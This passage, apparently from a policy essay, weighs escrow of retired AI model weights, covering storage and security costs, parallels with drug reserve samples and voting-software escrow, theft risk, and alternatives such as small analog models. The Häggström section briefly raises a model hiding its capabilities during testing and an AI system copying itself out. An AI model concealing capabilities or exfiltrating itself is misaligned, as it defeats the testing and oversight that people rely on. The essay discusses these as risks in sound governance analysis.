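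Running the model costs far more than storing it. A 2-terabyte model needs about 32 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) uses a cloud price of $12.29 per GPU-hour in its estimate, while the more recent costs reported for the proof system Sable imply about $3.70. At those prices, 32 GPUs cost between $118 and $393 an hour, so running the model for a few hours costs as much as storing it for a year. Restoring and testing one model for 48 hours would cost roughly $5,700 to $18,900, plus the engineers' time.

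Security is probably the largest expense and the hardest to estimate. One engineer at an assumed $200,000 a year would cost more than seven times as much as one copy of all 48 versions, and guarding frontier weights against a hostile state would require much more than one engineer.

It seems fair for developers to pay for storage and security, since they benefit from the published scores. Applicants could pay for the computing, as Johnson and Obradovich suggest. A fund for those who can't afford it would address the concern raised in the vale.rocks essay that only the well-off could study old models.

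### Reserve samples of generic drugs

US drug regulation has a rule for a nearly identical problem. A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually has to show, in a bioequivalence study, that the body absorbs it like the original. In the late 1980s, investigators found that some companies had run these studies on the brand-name drug, passing it off as the generic they planned to sell.

Federal rules (Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sections 320.38 and 320.63) now require whoever ran the study to keep samples of both drugs. If an outside laboratory did the testing, that laboratory keeps them. The samples must be large enough for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to repeat all required release tests five times. The laboratory must store them away from the testing area, with restricted access, for at least five years after approval. If it goes out of business, it must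 transfer them to an independent third party. Under FDA guidance, the laboratory also picks the samples at random from the company's shipment, so that the company can't set aside special ones.

An AI rule could copy most of this. It could make the evaluator pick the files to deposit, require a successor if the holder closes, and count the retention period from a clear date. But AI developers run most of their own tests, so there is often no outside laboratory to take the sample. Drug companies also accept the rule because they can't sell the drug without approval, while AI developers generally don't need approval to sell a model.

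Theft is also more serious with model weights than with tablets, because a copy of the weights is the entire product, while a few stolen tablets wouldn't let a thief supply the whole market. Testing differs too. A chemist can test a tablet on any suitable machine, but a model's score depends on the code and settings used with it.

### Certified voting software

Under the US Election Assistance Commission's voluntary federal certification programme, an accredited laboratory compiles a voting system's software from source code in a controlled process. This version, called a trusted build, goes to a repository that the commission has approved. The manufacturer must also give election officials a way to check that the software on their machines matches the certified version.

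North Carolina goes further and requires vendors to place their source code, build scripts and documentation with an independent escrow agent. The build scripts are useful because source code is of little use if nobody can compile it. The AI equivalent of build scripts is the serving code and set-up.

Deposited AI models can't be checked the way deposited voting software can. A county has its voting machines in the building and can compare a hash of the installed software with the deposited copy. An AI customer sees only answers from the provider's servers, so a deposited copy wouldn't prove what those servers run. Experts also can't find faults in billions of weights by reading them, as they can with source code. Certified voting software changes slowly because changes need review, while an AI developer may update a model several times a year. An AI escrow scheme would therefore have to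 accept deposits automatically, with a few checks on each instead of a long review.

### Theft

Every additional copy gives thieves another target. Suppose, for illustration, that each site had an independent 1% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% with one site and about 26% with three. Keeping weights in several places for a long time therefore requires strong protection.

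Extra copies add less risk if they are encrypted and kept offline, with the key shares stored elsewhere. A thief who got the file would still need three of the shares to decrypt it. While a model is on sale, its unencrypted weights are loaded on many networked machines, which are probably easier to attack. After the model is retired, the escrow copy accounts for more of the remaining risk because it may be one of the few copies left.

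Helpful-only versions are the hardest case because a thief could use one for harm immediately, without having to train away refusals first. The developer could keep these versions on its own premises under an outsider's seal, allow only supervised runs, and never schedule them for release. Escrow would then offer less protection if the company failed, but this is probably the right compromise for the most dangerous models.

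### Models that may have to be destroyed

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that researchers need old models but objects to Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its released models. He argues that tests before release are unreliable, partly because a capable model may hide what it can do. A company could therefore discover, months after a launch, that its model is extremely good at something like building biological weapons. It would have to shut the model down, and keeping the weights might be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy itself out. He concludes that Anthropic shouldn't keep its promise in such a case, and that it shouldn't have made the promise if such a case is plausible.

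This is a good argument against an unconditional promise, but an escrow agreement can include an exception. Split keys also make destruction easier. If three of the five holders destroy their shares and the developer deletes its own copies and the key, every encrypted copy, including stolen ones, immediately becomes useless.

In Häggström's example, the developer's tests missed a catastrophic ability, and outsiders would most want to examine tests that failed in this way. A reader commenting on the essay suggested keeping such a model offline in a high-security facility for a limited time so that safety researchers could study it, and then deleting it. This seems right for most cases. If a model is too dangerous to keep even briefly, the holder could destroy everything except the transcripts and the hash.

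The decision to destroy a model can't be left to the developer alone, since a company might claim a model is dangerous in order to get rid of evidence. The agreement could let any holder freeze access immediately but require a regulator to approve the destruction. In a real emergency, the regulator might have to give approval within hours.

### Trade secrets and legal claims

A full deposit contains much of what a competitor would want to know, such as the model's size and design, its prompts and how its filters work. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a tension between protecting a closed model and giving evaluators the access they need. Escrow prolongs this tension because the holder keeps the secrets for years.

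The risk comes mostly from people who read the files, and few people would need to. A holder can store an encrypted deposit without opening it, and an enclave can run it without showing the weights to the applicant. The secrets also lose value as models age, though not completely. The vale.rocks essay points out that an old model may still contain methods its developer uses in newer ones.

In 2005, the voting machine manufacturer Diebold withdrew from North Carolina's market instead of complying with the state's escrow law for voting software, partly because its machines used Microsoft's Windows, whose source code it couldn't deposit. AI developers also rely on other companies' software, such as GPU libraries. Escrow rules should therefore let developers list the exact versions of any components they have no right to deposit.

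The holder could also face lawsuits, because some models reproduce copyrighted text and transcripts may contain personal data. Johnson and Obradovich suggest that developers shouldn't face penalties for keeping old models available. That protection would have to cover the holder too, at least for storage and supervised tests.

### Alternatives to escrow

The simplest alternative is for the developer to keep the only copy and regularly show, with a proof of retrievability, that it still has the file. This creates no new copies, but proving that the file exists doesn't show that anyone can still run it. The developer also still decides who may test the model. If the company fails, its creditors may have no interest in the proofs or the model.

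Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, would instead link the strength of a claim to the evidence that others can check. Their proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. It has three tiers:

| Evidence | When it applies | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Anything the results support |
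| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | Background only, not that a model is below a danger threshold |

For the controlled tier, five to seven academics and staff of national safety institutes would examine the material in confidence. They would serve three-year terms and step aside if they had worked with the developer in the past five years. The material would stay with secure hosts, such as national institutes, METR or university laboratories. A pilot would handle at most five papers per conference. The plan is the most detailed of those discussed here and includes draft questions for authors.

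The plan's main weakness is that it would miss developers' most important safety claims, which they publish in system cards that no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't need peer review to release a model. The panel would also review the evidence only once, around the time of publication, and the plan doesn't require anyone to keep the model afterwards.

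The rule about weaker claims would work well alongside escrow. A developer that declined to deposit a version could still publish its score, but regulators and customers would give that score less weight as evidence that the model is safe. Developers would therefore have a reason to deposit versions even if no law required it.

Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, propose that developers release a small "analog" of each frontier model within three months of the main release. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights as the original, and developers would train it on the original's training data and outputs. The researchers estimate a cost of about $93,000 for a model with 8 billion weights, most of it for training.

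An analog can't settle a dispute about a score, because a model with a twentieth of the weights will usually do worse. It could help researchers develop safety methods, if those methods also work on the full-sized model. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment that found a way to suppress a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion weights. The method cut the behaviour from nearly 100% of trials to under 5% when transferred to models three and six times as large. But an analog under their rule would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the original, a much larger gap than the experiment tested.

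Their argument that analogs would be safe is also in some tension with their argument that analogs would be useful. They argue that analogs would be too weak for serious misuse, but also cite compression methods that lose less than 2% of a model's capability. An analog that good would be more informative but also more dangerous to publish.

| Approach | Can outsiders rerun the exact version? | Extra copies of the full model | Survives the developer's failure? |
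|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Yes, under supervision | One or more | Yes, if the holder has funding |
| Developer keeps the only copy and proves it | Only if the developer agrees or the law compels it | None | Doubtful |
| Confidential review with weaker claims | Perhaps, during the review | Usually none | The review does, but perhaps not the model |
| Small analog model | No | None | Yes, but only the analog |

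If nobody deposited a model, its saved outputs may be all that remains. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) collects English and Czech texts written by language models. It mostly samples closed models while they are available and leaves out open ones, which it can archive whole and run later. The project started too late to sample the original GPT-3, which it describes as "probably lost forever", although OpenAI may still have the weights.
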